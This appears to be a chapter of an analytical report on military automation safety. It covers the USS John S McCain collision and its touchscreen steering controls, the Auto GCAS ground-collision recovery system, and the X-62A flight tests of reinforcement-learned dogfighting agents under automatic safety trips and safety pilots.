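The crew could steer the McCain from five stations, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official investigation. The stations included the helm, the "lee helm" beside it, and an emergency station near the stern. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations involved had to confirm a transfer of steering. In backup manual mode, any station could take over without the consent of the station that was steering. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could take control at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

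The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had ordered backup mode at about 04:36. At 05:19 he saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust speed at the same time, and ordered a sailor at the lee helm to take over the speed. While the crew were moving speed control, somebody moved the steering too. In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, said that someone had probably taken the steering from the lee helm by mistake. The three sailors at the consoles all denied touching anything that could have moved it, and Miller and colleagues report that the Navy never established exactly what happened.

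Each console showed which station had control, in a small box of green text slightly larger than ordinary document type. Neither sailor noticed it. The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and called out that he had lost steering. The steering gear was working. He had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current, and when control moved, the rudder centred itself and the ship began to drift left.

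Unlinked throttles made the turn much worse. The McCain has two propeller shafts, and the crew normally kept their throttles "ganged", or linked, so that moving one moved both. Transferring speed control to another console unlinked them, and the sailor taking over had to relink them by ticking a box on the screen. The lee helmsman remembered doing this, but according to the logs the throttles stayed separate. When the captain ordered the ship to slow, only the port shaft slowed. The starboard shaft kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, and pushed the ship further left. Based on the courses in the Singapore report, the ship turned about 12 degrees in the minute before the order to slow and about 22 degrees in the minute after it.

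The officers were looking for a steering fault and could not make sense of the indicator, which showed a centred rudder while the ship swung left. Pressing the red override button at a station would have brought steering back to that station. The NTSB found that the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed the one on the bridge as soon as they thought they had lost steering. Many of the crew believed the button sent control to the stern. When an officer ordered the stern station to take over, a sailor there pressed its button, and then somebody on the bridge pressed the bridge button and took control back. Steering moved between stations three times in 16 seconds, during which the stern console briefly put the rudder hard left.

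The tanker struck the destroyer 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call. The tanker's master had assumed the McCain would pass ahead, and neither ship sounded a warning. A sleeping compartment below the McCain's waterline flooded in less than a minute, and only two of the 12 sailors in it got out. One of them swam through wreckage and fuel, and found the blindfolded escape drill he had done on joining the ship essential to his survival.

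### Training, manuals and a captain who distrusted the system

The crew had no comparable preparation for the new controls. The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times, and could remember practising the split between steering and speed once or twice. The lee helmsman and the sailor supervising both consoles had come from USS Antietam, a cruiser with a different steering system, and had been cleared for duty on the McCain without proper training. The chief petty officer in charge of that training had received at most an hour of instruction. The lee helmsman also said he had not slept the night before, according to Professional Mariner.

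The manual on board was three years out of date. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls Behind the Navy's Worst Maritime Accident in 40 Years* describes how reporters used the Navy's technical manual to build a replica of the consoles. The manual did not mention the button that ganged the throttles, or fully explain how to split steering and speed in backup mode, so even a more diligent crew could not have learned either from it.

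In a 2017 statement, the US Navy blamed the collision mainly on complacency, overconfidence and a failure to follow procedures. It also conceded that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure. Overconfidence describes one of Sanchez's decisions better than it describes the crew's handling of the screens. Three of his officers had advised him to bring a larger and more specialised team on watch before the ship entered the strait. He waited because he wanted his sailors to get more rest. The Navy believes a collision would have been unlikely if he had taken the advice.

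Sanchez's choice of backup mode is harder to criticise. IBNS had raised 63 alerts that August, mostly about steering, and the crew had cleared most of them quickly, usually by rebooting. Sanchez had discussed the system with two other captains in Japan, and all three thought the automated functions too complex for crowded waters. His distrust was based on experience, but it led him to a mode without the safeguard against accidental transfers, and no one had made that danger clear to him. Discussions of calibrated trust usually concern how far to rely on the automation, but an operator who switches it off is relying on the fallback and needs to know how that can fail too.

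### What the Navy changed

According to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The board listed backup mode as a contributing factor and found separately that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy prosecuted Sanchez and the chief petty officer, who both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Miller and colleagues report no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or fielding IBNS.

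Before those prosecutions began, the Navy sent every destroyer new instructions, warning that crews could transfer control by accident and requiring captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used IBNS, as Sanchez had been trying to do. In autumn 2018 it issued a second set of instructions, requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control properly. Naval Technology reported that the NTSB recommended that destroyers stay in computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency, which was the opposite of what the three captains had concluded.

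The Navy also asked crews what they wanted. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding, said the most common answer was physical throttles, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). He described the touchscreens as a case of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". No Navy specification had governed bridge design, so shipbuilders had a lot of say in it. The Navy planned to start installing physical throttles on every destroyer with touchscreen ones in the summer of 2020, after testing the change and preparing the training. Miller and colleagues write that the plan covers 32 existing destroyers over seven years, as well as new ships.

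Sailors may prefer physical throttles because they are used to them, so a survey of preferences does not show that these throttles prevent accidents. The NTSB argued more convincingly that an operator can see or feel whether two levers are moving together. On the McCain, physical levers would have exposed the mismatch that nobody noticed on the screen.

### Three explanations of military accidents

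In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding uses the McCain collision to compare three theories of how software contributes to military accidents. One is Perrow's normal accident theory, which Scharre used to argue that some failures like Patriot's are inevitable. It applies to systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways people cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can contain it. Complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the system, but tight coupling calls for central control, and no organisation can fully provide both.

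Much of the McCain case fits, because several small errors combined within minutes in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. But Task & Purpose reported that the NTSB called the separate transfer of each shaft's throttle "unnecessarily complex", and designers can remove unnecessary complexity. Ding adds that the problem was predictable, because replacing mechanical throttles with touchscreens went against Defense Department standards and the principles of the Navy's own human-factors engineers.

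High reliability theorists are more hopeful. They studied organisations with good safety records, such as the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, and attributed those records to deference to expertise, a habit of learning from failures, and the ability to centralise or delegate authority as the situation required. The McCain had little of this. Its crew was tired and badly trained, and it had no specialist IBNS technician because senior commanders had waived the requirement for one. The ship's officers had classed the IBNS as a major problem by March 2017, but the Navy's database of problems with major ship systems contained no report mentioning it until 2018.

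The strongest support for this theory comes from the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, which collided with a merchant ship off Japan two months before the McCain collision, killing seven sailors. The Fitzgerald did not have IBNS. The US Navy found that its crew was poorly trained, tired and used to faulty radar, and that the ship's leaders had not looked into the causes of a near-collision the month before. Such weaknesses were evidently enough to cause a fatal collision without a touchscreen. IBNS had been at sea since 2011 without a major accident before the McCain collision. Two ships are too few to settle the matter, but the comparison suggests that the new controls were most dangerous when a crew was already struggling.

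Ding objects that organisational culture cannot explain why the Navy had an accident-prone system to begin with. He also points out that high reliability theorists regard it as an advantage when experienced operators can bypass procedures, whereas Sanchez removed a safeguard by avoiding the normal mode. But the theory recommends deferring to people who understand the equipment, and Sanchez had little expertise in IBNS despite his 19 years in the Navy, which weakens the second objection.

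Ding's own explanation, software development lifecycle theory, starts years before the accident. Like Hawley, Ding blames the usual American way of buying military software, a "waterfall" process in which officials fix the requirements first and operators try the result near the end. One study of military aviation mishaps attributed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage, which is when operators have least say. Ding describes three paths from this process to an accident:

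- Poor interfaces. Developers who rarely meet operators build controls that satisfy the requirements but confuse people under stress. On the McCain, the small green text and the separate throttles are examples. Operators of the system told the Navy that they regularly disabled the touchscreen to avoid changing the rudder by accident.
- Undiscovered vulnerabilities. Developers misjudge how people will use the system. Ding's example is from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Its timing had drifted during a long period of continuous operation. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a reboot. Captains who used an emergency steering mode as routine may have surprised the designers of IBNS in a similar way.
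- Known faults that are too late to fix. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army had already paid for it and fielded it anyway. IBNS had a component that malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships, and the Navy's answer in 2014 was to tell sailors to delete some of them. That fault had no evident part in the collision.

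Ding sets a demanding standard for evidence that would favour his theory over the others. The accident should result from a known vulnerability that arose from how the software was developed, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been solved by more training. The McCain collision does not meet this standard, because the separate throttles added complexity and a crew that understood the red button would probably have avoided the tanker. The case is better evidence for Ding's more modest claim that bad development makes it harder for an organisation to be reliable. Even on a well-run ship, it would have been hard to teach the crew a procedure that the manual left out.

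### The Kabul airlift and what four cases can prove

Ding also discusses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, and he contrasts the accidents with a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days, scheduling the arrivals and departures with software from Kessel Run, its in-house development unit. Kessel Run releases software in small steps and revises it with the people who use it. The programme it replaced had begun in 2006 and a decade later still had little contact with its users.

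The evacuation soon needed more flights than the planning tool could handle, and the tool began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours the developers had made several fixes, testing them on a separate copy of the system while liaison officers relayed what planners needed. The head of Kessel Run at the time said this would have been impossible with software delivered all at once.

This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs. It is weaker evidence that such contact prevents failures, because the developers still had not planned for one of the demands placed on the tool. The favourable accounts also come largely from the people who built the software or commanded the operation. The stakes were lower than on the McCain, too. Ding notes that a mishap might have left an aircraft without refuelling support and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers.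 A fix within 12 hours is quick for a scheduling tool, but the McCain's crew had just over three minutes to respond before the collision.

Three accidents and one success, all American, cannot show how much the development process changes the risk. If waterfall was the normal way to buy military software, most accidents would involve waterfall software even if the method did not make accidents more likely. If 90% of systems had been built that way and the method made no difference to safety, three accidents picked at random would all involve waterfall systems 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A proper comparison would also need to include waterfall systems that worked safely and iterative ones that failed.

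Ding traces the causes within each case rather than relying on frequencies, and he deliberately chose accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate the rival theories. This makes his argument more persuasive than a simple count would, but its strength depends on the details of each case. The details of the McCain collision support all three theories to some degree.

Iterative development also has hazards, one of which is that a system can change faster than its manuals and training. Northrop Grumman kept improving IBNS after its first installation, so the controls could differ from one destroyer to the next, and the instructions on the McCain's bridge no longer matched its version. There is little sign that operators shaped these changes, so they were not iterative in Ding's sense, but changes that operators ask for can cause the same problem. The Navy now warns sailors in Naval Safety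 Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* that a qualification on one version of a system may not prepare them to operate another safely, and asks whether upgrades come with new training.

This is easier to manage for a planning tool in one operations centre than for a fleet. The Navy intended to convert more than 60 destroyers to IBNS but could convert only three or four a year. The work would take at least 15 years, with several versions at sea throughout. Each improvement helps the crew that receives it but adds a difference for sailors who transfer from other ships. Ding himself doubts that continuous delivery without fixed requirements suits systems such as nuclear command and control. Fixed requirements at least give testers and trainers something stable to work from.

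Retraining a model can alter its behaviour without altering the screen, which makes the change harder for an operator to notice than a moved button is for a sailor who changes ships. This will matter more if armed forces start replacing models within weeks of their release.

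## Automatic ground collision avoidance: how fighter pilots came to accept a machine that takes the controls

The McCain's crew lost control of a ship whose steering gear was working. Similarly, fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. To prevent these crashes, the US Air Force uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls when a crash is seconds away, pulls the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it with NASA and Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer. It has saved more than a dozen pilots, although pilots at first put up "fierce resistance", according to Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021).

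These crashes account for 26% of Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Some pilots are disoriented. In cloud, the inner ear gets used to a gradual bank, so a pilot who does not check the instruments can feel level while the aircraft is turning over. Others are concentrating too hard on a target or have too much to do. A hard turn can also drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery.

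In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, which makes the body feel over eight times its normal weight. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds while the instructor radioed "Two recover". The aircraft was less than four seconds from the ground when Auto GCAS rolled it upright and made it climb. According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the student later told NASA engineers that the experience had felt like waking up in bed.

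A warning would not have saved an unconscious pilot. Older systems relied on warnings, which often sounded when nothing was wrong, so pilots switched them off. A disoriented pilot might also misread a warning or make the wrong manoeuvre. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, reports that a Pentagon study of 2005–06 found no change in the rate of these crashes despite the addition of many warning systems.

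### How the system recovers an aircraft

Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. The software continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an emergency recovery began, and compares it with the ground ahead. When that path is about to touch the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

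As the aircraft nears the limit, two chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. They meet when the pull-up starts. The pilot can override the manoeuvre or turn the system off.

An example with round numbers shows how late the system can wait. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second (about 450 mph), so that it loses 100 metres of height every second. Assume that the roll takes one second. Of the 5 g in the pull-up, about 1 g only offsets gravity, which leaves 4 g, or roughly 40 m/s², to bend the flight path upwards. At constant speed the aircraft follows an arc of radius

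r = v²/a = 200²/40 = 1,000 m

and the height it loses before it is level is

r(1 − cos 30°) = 1,000 × 0.134 = 134 m.

| Part of the recovery | Height |
|---|---|
| Roll to wings level, 1 second | 100 m |
| Pull-up | 134 m |
| Lowest height at which a recovery can start | 234 m |
| Allowance of 1.5 seconds | 150 m |
| Greatest height at which the system should act | 384 m |

The 1.5-second figure comes from flight tests of how early an automatic recovery could begin without annoying pilots. At 384 metres, the aircraft is less than four seconds from the ground. A pilot who took the average 27 seconds to black out and recover would have needed to be 2,700 metres up when the blackout began.

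A warning has to come earlier than an automatic recovery because the pilot needs time to react. If the pilot took five seconds to notice the warning, understand it and respond, it would have to sound at 734 metres. A pilot who planned to attack a ground target and pull out at 500 metres would hear it on every run. Auto GCAS would not activate on those runs, because the pilot would pull out first. Auto GCAS activates only when almost no pilot would still be diving on purpose, whereas Patriot's crews had to pick out a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft.

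The required height rises steeply with speed. At 400 metres per second the pull-up alone would take four times as much height, or 536 metres. We can roughly check the formula against Air Force figures for a real dive. In March 2021 an F-22 over the Pacific was 42 degrees nose-down at about 800 mph when the system took over at 4,520 feet, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. It lost about 850 metres before levelling out at 1,730 feet. The formula gives 820 metres for a 5 g pull-up. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out any roll and the F-22 may not have pulled exactly 5 g.

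### Why preventing a crash came third

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three rules from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Under the first rule, the system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the aircraft's or the pilot's limits, or create a new danger. Under the second, it must leave pilots free to fly low, use weapons, dogfight and hold close formation.

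Taken literally, this order means that the software should not take control if it cannot tell whether a manoeuvre would make things worse, even though some aircraft will then crash. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of accidents of the kinds that had happened before. They had a practical reason to accept less than 100%. Pilots could turn the system off, so a version that could prevent every crash but kept interrupting attacks might have saved fewer people.

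In 1997, the developers ran flight tests with Sweden to find out what pilots would tolerate. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Previous researchers had looked for a minimum height, but these tests measured time, and a single figure fitted different conditions. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it was as forceful as one they would fly themselves and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

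Engineers called this interval the nuisance budget, and all the system's errors had to fit inside it. The terrain map, the aircraft's estimated position and the prediction of how it will pull up may each be slightly wrong, so the software starts the recovery a little early. In the example above, these precautions can total 150 metres before pilots start to object.

### Thirty years from prototype to squadron

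Work on automatic ground collision avoidance began in 1984 on an experimental F-16. The first version used a radar altimeter to measure the aircraft's height and covered only some kinds of flying. A digital terrain map followed in the early 1990s, but front-line aircraft lacked the data storage to use one, according to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*. By 1996 the Air Force had no money left for the project, so the team looked for partners abroad and Sweden joined. A version that worked across the F-16's full range of flight was flying by 1998.

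Squadrons waited another 16 years, and technology explains less of this delay than of the first. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report that test pilots told them combat systems often got funding ahead of safety systems. Some people in the Air Force also believed that such crashes "weed out the weak" and that a good pilot would not need help.

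Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the halted programme in 2003. He found that the study used to justify stopping it listed accidents without the number of hours flown, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, with fewer due to combat and mechanical failure. He estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

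It helped that the Secretary of Defense had told the armed forces in May 2003 to halve their accidents. The Pentagon later concluded in its business case that fighters could meet that goal only with Auto GCAS. Supporters also argued that the system would preserve combat strength, since the force loses a fighter whatever causes the crash.

The final test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence, if the staged recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies. The testers replayed typical F-16 crashes to try to make the recoveries realistic. They also flew low among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to look for unwanted activations, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight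 testing*. The F-16 was easy to start with because computers already ran its flight controls, so engineers could add the system mostly as software. Older designs such as the F-15 lack this advantage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Air Force fielded Auto GCAS on later F-16s in 2014, but the US Navy took much longer. In the fiscal 2019 defence law, Congress asked the Navy to make its F/A-18s safer, but little happened for years, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 automatic ground collision avoidance makes strides*. In October 2024 an EA-18G Growler, the F/A-18's electronic-warfare version, hit terrain near Mount Rainier, killing its crew of two. The Navy has since said that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy is about to start fitting the system to Super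 Hornets and Growlers.

### What pilots thought of it

The most detailed study of trust in Auto GCAS covers 15 experimental test pilots. Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed them, and observed them at air bases, conferences and social events. Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they trusted the system against how capable they thought it was. They tended to trust it too little at first, but their trust eventually came close to matching its perceived capability. Nearly two-thirds would accept a system that acted entirely on its own and notified the pilot afterwards.

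Lyons and colleagues, reporting on the same interviews, identify the near-absence of false alarms as the main reason for this trust. Pilots had also seen the system work in tests, could tell from the chevrons when it was about to act, and recognised the recovery manoeuvre from their training. These findings are probably too favourable to the system. The pilots had helped to develop it, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge a possible positive bias. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show which feature mattered most.

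Some test pilots worried that pilots would trust the system too much. Three of the 15 expected it to change how people fly, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower with it. The chevrons could encourage this by showing how close the aircraft is to the limit. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who assessed it for front-line use wanted them on.

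Overconfidence would have to be extreme to cancel out the benefit. If Auto GCAS prevents 98% of these crashes, pilots would have to get into dives that would otherwise be fatal 50 times as often for deaths to return to their earlier level. But the 98% applies to past accidents, and pilots who used the system as a combat aid might crash in new ways that it handles less well.

Operational pilots had far less experience with the system. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* surveyed 142 active-duty F-16 pilots shortly after the system entered service to test how their use of it related to its perceived usefulness and ease of use. Only about 12% had experienced an activation, so most were judging a system that had never taken control of their aircraft. A single survey also cannot establish what caused their attitudes.

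Reputation matters a great deal in that situation. Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they were more willing to trust new technology when another pilot presented it. The researchers also heard rumours that Auto GCAS did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed were fitted with it. Many pilots thought it would help their colleagues but did not mention their own safety, and a pilot who thinks that way could switch it off.

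The Air Force funded a four-year field study to follow trust among front-line pilots, beginning with visits to Hill Air Force Base in Utah, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Less formally, a writer for the aviation site Fighter Sweep interviewed a number of current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system, though pilots who did may have been less willing to talk.

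### Counting the saves

By the latest public count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin in Israel, gave this figure at a conference while announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on 2 December. The figure may be out of date, because the U.S. Air Force already counted 12 F-16s in April 2022, along with three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022).

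The F-22s are missing from Lockheed Martin's figure partly because the company and the Air Force Safety Center disagree about what counts as a save. The Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents. Lockheed Martin, following a separate Defense Department analysis, accepts only one, in which a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled almost upside down. In one of the other two, in 2016, the pilot heard an alert and recovered the aircraft without help. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot had not realised that the jet was descending towards the sea. Counting such a case as a save requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. There is little doubt that an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would have crashed, so most of the F-16 saves are probably sound.

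Like the study that Mapes rejected, a count of saves does not include flying hours. It also leaves out failures. A better measure would be the rate of ground collisions among aircraft with the system switched on, compared with the rate before 2014. The closest public substitute is a statement by Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at AFRL and former F-16 pilot, that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's F-16 Block 40 and 50 aircraft. Price worked on the technology, but a single well-known crash could disprove his claim.

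Auto GCAS has had faults in service, and the squadron that tested it was still checking fixes for them in 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. None of the accounts of its service record describes a crash it caused. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* mentions that a pilot in the Thunderbirds display team died in 2018 after losing consciousness, but that death would count as a failure of Auto GCAS only if the system was fitted and switched on and the aircraft had enough height to recover.

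### Why this automation suited its task

Auto GCAS deals with one hazard, and engineers could specify the task almost completely because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and they know how an F-16 responds to its controls. They wrote the software's rules themselves instead of training it on examples, and could check those rules against past crashes, so the system avoids most of the difficulties that come with learned components. The test for taking over is also clear, since it depends on whether the recovery path clears the ground.

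The division of work between pilot and machine matters as much as the engineering. The operators Bainbridge described lost their skills because they watched a machine do their job. With automatic ground collision avoidance, pilots stay in practice because they still do the flying while the system monitors the flight, and nobody has to stay alert for a rare failure. The arrangement resembles run-time assurance, with a human pilot in place of the learned component. The X-62A programme later extended the idea to learned controllers.

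A mistaken recovery also usually does little harm. In open sky the pilot loses a few seconds, though it may spoil an attack or, at worst, endanger another aircraft in close formation. A mistaken Patriot launch can kill a friendly crew, so an automatic launch based on information of the same quality would be much harder to justify.

Even mid-air collisions, a closely related hazard, have proved more difficult to prevent. They account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and AFRL demonstrated software in 2017 that could prevent them as well as ground collisions. But no map can show where other aircraft will be, so each jet would have to receive the others' positions over a fast, encrypted data link. When AFRL described the project ahead of planned F-35 tests in 2022, it still had no link suitable for front-line use.

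## The X-62A: flying machine-learned pilots in a real fighter

Auto GCAS uses simple, rule-based software to protect human pilots from a fatal mistake. In September 2023 the US Air Force used similar protection for machine-learned agents. Over two weeks at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the agents flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot.

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The tests were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme begun in 2019 by the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). ACE used dogfighting as a hard test problem, not as its goal. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Colonel James Valpiani, who then ran the Air Force Test Pilot School, explained that neither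 civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. ACE therefore had to fly the agents safely without an established certification process.

### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The agents learned to fight by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the result, and adjusts itself to increase its reward. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the developers, describes millions of simulated dogfights a day, with the best agents promoted to face stronger opponents. In August 2020, the winner of a contest among eight teams beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that those early agents had not learned safety rules, including the ones that keep a pilot from breaking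 the jet. The winning agent could therefore ignore limits that a real pilot has to respect.

DARPA had planned to try the agents on small-scale aircraft next but went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. AFRL counts 12, shared between ACE and AFRL's own programme for longer-range combat. Three companies and a university laboratory supplied ACE's agents, which fought simulated opponents.

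More flights followed in April 2023, and the crewed F-16 joined in September. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (probably their combined speed). The X-62A started some fights at a disadvantage.

The X-62A team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the official totals in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but the other accounts include the dogfights in that total. The team reprogrammed the agents almost daily. In some cases it flew an updated agent within 14 hours, according to Edwards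 Air Force Base's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*.

Officials have not released the win–loss record. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", and a co-founder of Shield AI told The War Zone that its agent wins 99.9% of engagements. Neither described the conditions, and Shield AI sells the product. The public evidence about the agents' flight safety is much better than the evidence about their combat ability.

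### What the simulator had missed

After the December flights, ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In one that Shield AI describes, its agent closed on the other aircraft too aggressively when lining up a gun shot, which made the engagements difficult to fly in real flight. The test pilots suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. Shield AI says precision and safety improved in the next tests but gives no figures.

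Hawley and Ding both argue that operators should shape a system while developers can still change it. On the X-62A, a pilot's comment after one flight could change the agent's behaviour on the next. Each change could also have introduced new errors, as retraining did in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, and nobody could have checked a new agent thoroughly for them overnight. The team could accept this risk only because other safeguards were in place to prevent an accident.

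More flights could not close every gap between the simulator and combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries. The human F-16 pilot in the 2023 tests made unpredictable decisions but had agreed on the rules beforehand.

### The layers of protection

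Mock combat is dangerous even between human pilots, so air forces have training rules for it. ACE's developers wrote such rules as numerical limits. Two of these limits, according to Shield AI, required an agent to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft. Breaking either one led to a "knock it off" call, which ends an exercise. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the official programme update, which also lists limits on when an agent may use its simulated weapons. Penalising an agent for breaking rules during training teaches it to break them rarely, but cannot guarantee that it never will.

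Shield AI tested each agent in a detailed simulation, then on real aircraft hardware on the ground, and finally in supervised flight. Valpiani said that agents moved to live flight only after simulations showed they were routinely safe. It is unclear how much of this sequence the team repeated after each change. Engineers sometimes loaded new software from laptops beside the aircraft, or after take-off, which left little time for a full review.

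An official from AFRL's programme credited the speed of these updates to the X-62A's "safety trips". The aircraft's monitors check more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands it to a safety pilot. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s, and the Test Pilot School did not change it when upgrading the aircraft to carry learned agents. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

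That rating makes sense if we distinguish predicting a system's outputs from bounding them. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a set of slides by the colonel who directed the F-35's operational test team, includes a flowchart for deciding whether a system is ready for flight test. If testers cannot predict the system's outputs but can bound them with physical certainty, they may proceed and calculate the risk from the bounds. If they cannot bound the outputs either, they must redesign the system or the test. The X-62A's agents were unpredictable in detail, but the trips bounded what they could do to the aircraft.

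The safety pilots were the last safeguard, and they could disengage the agent independently of the trips. Gray described a trip as "disconcerting" because the situation still seems to be getting worse for a moment, but the pilot then receives an aircraft that the system has already stabilised. On the McCain, by contrast, control moved between stations while the rudder was hard over and nobody was sure who had control.

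### What the safety pilots' record covers

According to Kohler, the pilots aboard never needed to "activate the safety switch" during the dogfights. Hefron went further, telling reporters that the pilots never had to take control from the AI. Both statements are about people intervening, so the automatic trips could still have disconnected an agent to protect the aircraft without anyone touching the switch.

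In DARPA's video about the programme, another speaker says that there were no violations of the training rules during the test campaign. That is a stronger claim, although an agent could obey every rule and still come close enough to some other limit to cause a trip. The pilots' record mainly shows that the other layers made it unnecessary for them to intervene. The number of trips, with the reason for each, would show how often an agent needed protecting, and would be the most useful safety figure the programme could release.

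Twenty-one flights are a small sample. If none needed a human takeover, the formula from the first section gives an upper bound of about 13% per flight on the takeover rate, with 95% confidence. That bound assumes the same agent flew each time, but the pilots switched between several agents, and engineers kept changing them. All of the evidence also comes from the programme and its contractors. It is enough to establish that the agents flew demanding manoeuvres near another aircraft without an accident, but too little to estimate a failure rate for any of them.

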